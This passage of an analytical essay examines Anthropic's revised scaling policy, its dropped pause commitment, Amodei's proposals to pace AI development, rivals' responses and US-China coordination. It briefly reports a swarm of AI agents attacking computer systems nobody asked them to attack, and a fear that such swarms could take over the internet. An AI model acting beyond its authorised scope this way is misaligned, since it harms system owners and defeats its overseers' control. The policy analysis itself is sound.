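| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

In the appendix, Anthropic doesn't promise to delay if even one careless competitor is close behind, the situation it gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. It can still choose to pause in that case, as Anthropic (2026) made explicit in April after readers found the wording unclear. The company now says in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing even where the appendix doesn't require it.

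The promise to match careful competitors resembles the rule that Dietz defends, on which members of a group should do their part if enough others will, except that the promise requires all the others to do theirs. If a company were 90% sure that each of four rivals would do its part, and treated their choices as independent, it would be only about 66% sure that all four would. Anthropic also asks for "strong evidence", whereas in the two-developer example a developer should hold back once it thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival will follow. On those figures, the company has promised less restraint than even a test that considers only its own options would require.

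Williams and Freund describe the change as a shift in Anthropic's starting point. The company used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors lacked similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when a company cannot tell what its rivals are doing. In that case the old policy favoured restraint, as Lawford-Smith's rule for organised groups does, while the new one allows the company to carry on. If every developer adopted the same appendix, each could wait for the others to show that they are careful, and none would have promised to go first.

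Anthropic's policy places some limits on using competitors as an excuse. Suppose Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its share of the risk is small compared with the risk others "unavoidably" create. It must say how its safeguards compare with theirs, what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

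The requirement to report on advocacy is close to the duty to influence others that Eggert suggests. The comparison with competitors is less demanding than a test of necessity. In the two-developer example, a company whose system adds 8 points of risk could truthfully say that its rival's adds 12, even if its own work prevented nothing. Its only excuse would then be that someone else will build anyway.

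The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines mainly by whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. The company revised this definition in April and July 2026, and says the threshold has been difficult to put into practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US securities regulators on November 10 that it had met the threshold. The company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. It had said the day before that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold.

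METR, an outside research organisation, examined Anthropic's non-public data and agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to a delay only if the company also has clear evidence that no competitor is close, or strong evidence that every competitor who is close is careful.

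### The quarrel over dropping the pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, says its biggest change is the move away from implied commitments to pause unilaterally. Williams and Freund report another argument for this change, which Karnofsky has made at length. If crossing a threshold would force a company to stop, the company has a strong reason to deny that it has crossed it. A promise meant to make the company cautious could then distort its judgement of the danger.

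In November, after removing the automatic pause, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold, as one would expect from this argument. But it might have made the same announcement under the old policy, because the facts had also changed. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

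Defenders of the change can also argue that some companies just behind the leaders would welcome a pause by Anthropic as a chance to overtake it. If so, they would almost certainly not pause too. Governments might react differently. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and could have led others to act. They doubt that anyone would react as strongly to a report in which a company called the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway.

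If Anthropic paused because it could no longer prove that its models were safe, others might reply that it had not proved them dangerous either. A pause would be more convincing if Anthropic waited for clearer evidence of danger, but by then the dangerous systems might already exist.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they think admitting this is better than keeping a promise the company would break. Still, they argue that if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. Karnofsky has said that sufficient regulation isn't looking likely, but an attempt can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail.

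A harsher critic, the blogger thezvi, accuses the company in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. This complaint is separate from the one about risk, because breaking a promise can wrong the people who relied on it even if it makes the world safer. Breaking promises also affects whether rivals hold back, since they have to judge whether Anthropic would too and have less reason to trust its next commitment.

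Another critic, Nathan Calvin, lists several signs that Anthropic is racing, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. They include the new policy, $500 billion of deals for computing power, and the remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with a list of costly choices, such as delaying a model called Mythos and supporting limits on chip exports. Thezvi accepts that these choices cost the company a good deal, but thinks it had little alternative in several cases.

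Anthropic's delay of Mythos is a small example of restraint by one developer. The delay evidently did not ruin the company, since Karpf (2026) describes it as currently winning the AI race in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* One delay cannot show what a long pause would do, but it is evidence against the idea that a careful company must always release its models as soon as it can.

The computing deals may matter more in the long run, because heavy spending commitments leave a company less ready, in Pinkert's sense, to stop. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that Anthropic's founders warned investors in writing, before the company's stock market listing, that building AI safely might require a slower pace. Shareholders who bought after reading this would have less reason to feel misled by a slowdown, but the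 company would still have to pay for the computers.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei calls for the whole industry to slow down. He says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He now thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety research.

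He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The damage was minor, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He wants to keep training models but slow how fast they improve, an approach he calls "pacing the frontier". The phrase is also the title of a July 2026 employees' letter that he links to.

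One of Amodei's three steps is for Anthropic to give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like what its employees have. Anthropic can do this alone and has committed to it. Another step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. No company can do this by itself, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The remaining step is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

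So he considers what companies in democracies could do together, but when he turns to China, he starts from what the democracies can do themselves. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would not let a slowdown allow China to overtake the United States, and that he supports restrictions on chips and stronger protection against the theft of AI models. Collective restraint among American companies is therefore central to his plan, while he would attempt restraint that includes China "to the extent this is possible".

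The evaluators would help with both agreements, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can check that its rivals have done so. METR's review gives some idea of what outsiders can learn. It lasted eleven weeks and covered models that Anthropic had not released, and METR published a conclusion that differed from the company's. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether this affected the findings. Checking a rival that has something to hide would be much harder. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, even the willing companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

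### What the other companies agreed to

Altman replied that he agreed about pacing frontier AI development and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds that, by his account, OpenAI had already been discussing the subject in recent weeks. His pledge shows that Anthropic's main rival was willing to match a burdensome measure, though the essay may not have persuaded him.

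Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He then said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public. Withholding releases would leave much of the danger Amodei describes in place, because the models that METR credits with speeding up Anthropic's research are unreleased and used internally. A developer could therefore follow Musk's suggestion and still keep accelerating AI progress.

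According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed with the call to slow down. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. If rivals only have to let evaluators in, restraint looks available even by the strictest of the earlier tests, which requires others to follow once one developer has done its part. Rivals would give up far more under a limit on speed, and general support for pacing is weak evidence that they would accept one.

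Whether rivals follow also matters to Anthropic's account of why it should exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says that the company can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. A developer that judges itself by its own options has to show this. He describes the plan as a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company leads others to copy its methods, and denies that the plan is to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

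As evidence, he says that when Anthropic hires people who chose it for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of the first Responsible Scaling Policy. Critics can reasonably ask why rivals who copy Anthropic's safeguards would ignore its pauses. The likely answer is that adopting safeguards requires less sacrifice than pausing, but then the race to the top may stop when safety requires a large sacrifice.

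If rivals imitate Anthropic, they may imitate its speed too. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field. He says in a footnote that a company that is not in front can still lead others towards better practices, though less powerfully. This weakens the case for staying in the lead, because Anthropic might keep much of its good influence from second place while adding less to the race. He would have to show that the leader's extra influence is worth the extra speed.

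Karpf objects instead that the company proposing the slowdown is in the lead. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. A slowdown can be in everyone's interest and still benefit the leader most, so rivals may want to negotiate its terms before they join.

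### Would a pause for everyone be desirable?

In the November essay, Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

In reply, thezvi asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. This question separates the options open to one developer from those open to everyone together. A pause that bound everyone would remove the worry about authoritarian states, so that worry is a reason only against stopping alone. The other two reasons would apply even if everyone could be relied on to stop. If Amodei thinks those two are sufficient, he rejects a collective pause too, and his case does not depend on the threat from China.

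He could consistently take that position and still favour collective restraint. If slow joint development is safer than either a race or a halt, as in one of the earlier examples, he should oppose both. This argument depends on whether slow development can be safe, and the blogger complains that Amodei asserts that it can without explaining how.

Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is in tension with the argument for dropping the pause commitment, which was that stopping alone could make the world less safe. The two positions are consistent if safety research would be useless in that case, because a careful developer would then contribute nothing by continuing. But if Anthropic could still make a dangerous situation slightly better, then by its own argument it should continue.

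### Washington and Beijing

President Trump refused to slow down and said, as Alberto reports, that "whoever wins AI wins". If his aim is for the United States to come first, building AI is necessary by definition. If his aim is to keep Americans safe and independent, he must also assume that China would overtake the United States during a slowdown. The remark gives no evidence for that, and Rendall and his co-authors saw no clear public sign that China was racing to superintelligence.

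The American government, unlike any company, can also slow all American developers at once by law. Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI may improve itself. Slowing all the developers, which the companies could only do collectively, is therefore one of the government's own options if Congress agrees, and the government can use it without trusting any of the companies.

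Suppose a race among American companies carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a law that slowed them all would reduce it to 12%. If the slowdown let China overtake them, however, the risk would be 30%. Let *c* be the chance of that, and assume that China would not overtake without the law. The law makes the world safer when

12(1 − *c*) + 30*c* < 20,

which is true if *c* is below about 44%. A government that counted Chinese domination as a further loss of 30 points would need *c* to be below about 17%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a state need not wait for its rival to agree before it slows down. It needs a large enough lead. Alberto and thezvi both think the American lead is large enough for this, though theirs are the judgements of commentators, and a government would want to check them against its own intelligence.

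In September the White House supported some collective measures. By Amodei's account, it used its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence to advocate industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for evaluators. Because the accord is voluntary, the careless developers that most need restraining can decline to follow it, but it could still help willing companies reassure one another.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and shut the country out of global AI governance. This resembles Karpf's complaint about Anthropic, but on behalf of a country. Amodei promises Americans that they can keep their lead under coordinated pacing, which gives China a reason to refuse. Export controls create a similar problem. They make it easier for the United States to slow down alone, because China is less likely to overtake it,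 but they also make an agreement between the two countries harder to reach. The newspaper objected to unequal terms, so its objection is little evidence of whether China would accept equal ones.

The White House also took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline would give each country early warning of accidents in the other's laboratories without requiring either to slow down, so agreeing to one is only slight evidence that either would. But a government that wanted to offer conditional restraint would now have a better chance of explaining its offer to the other.
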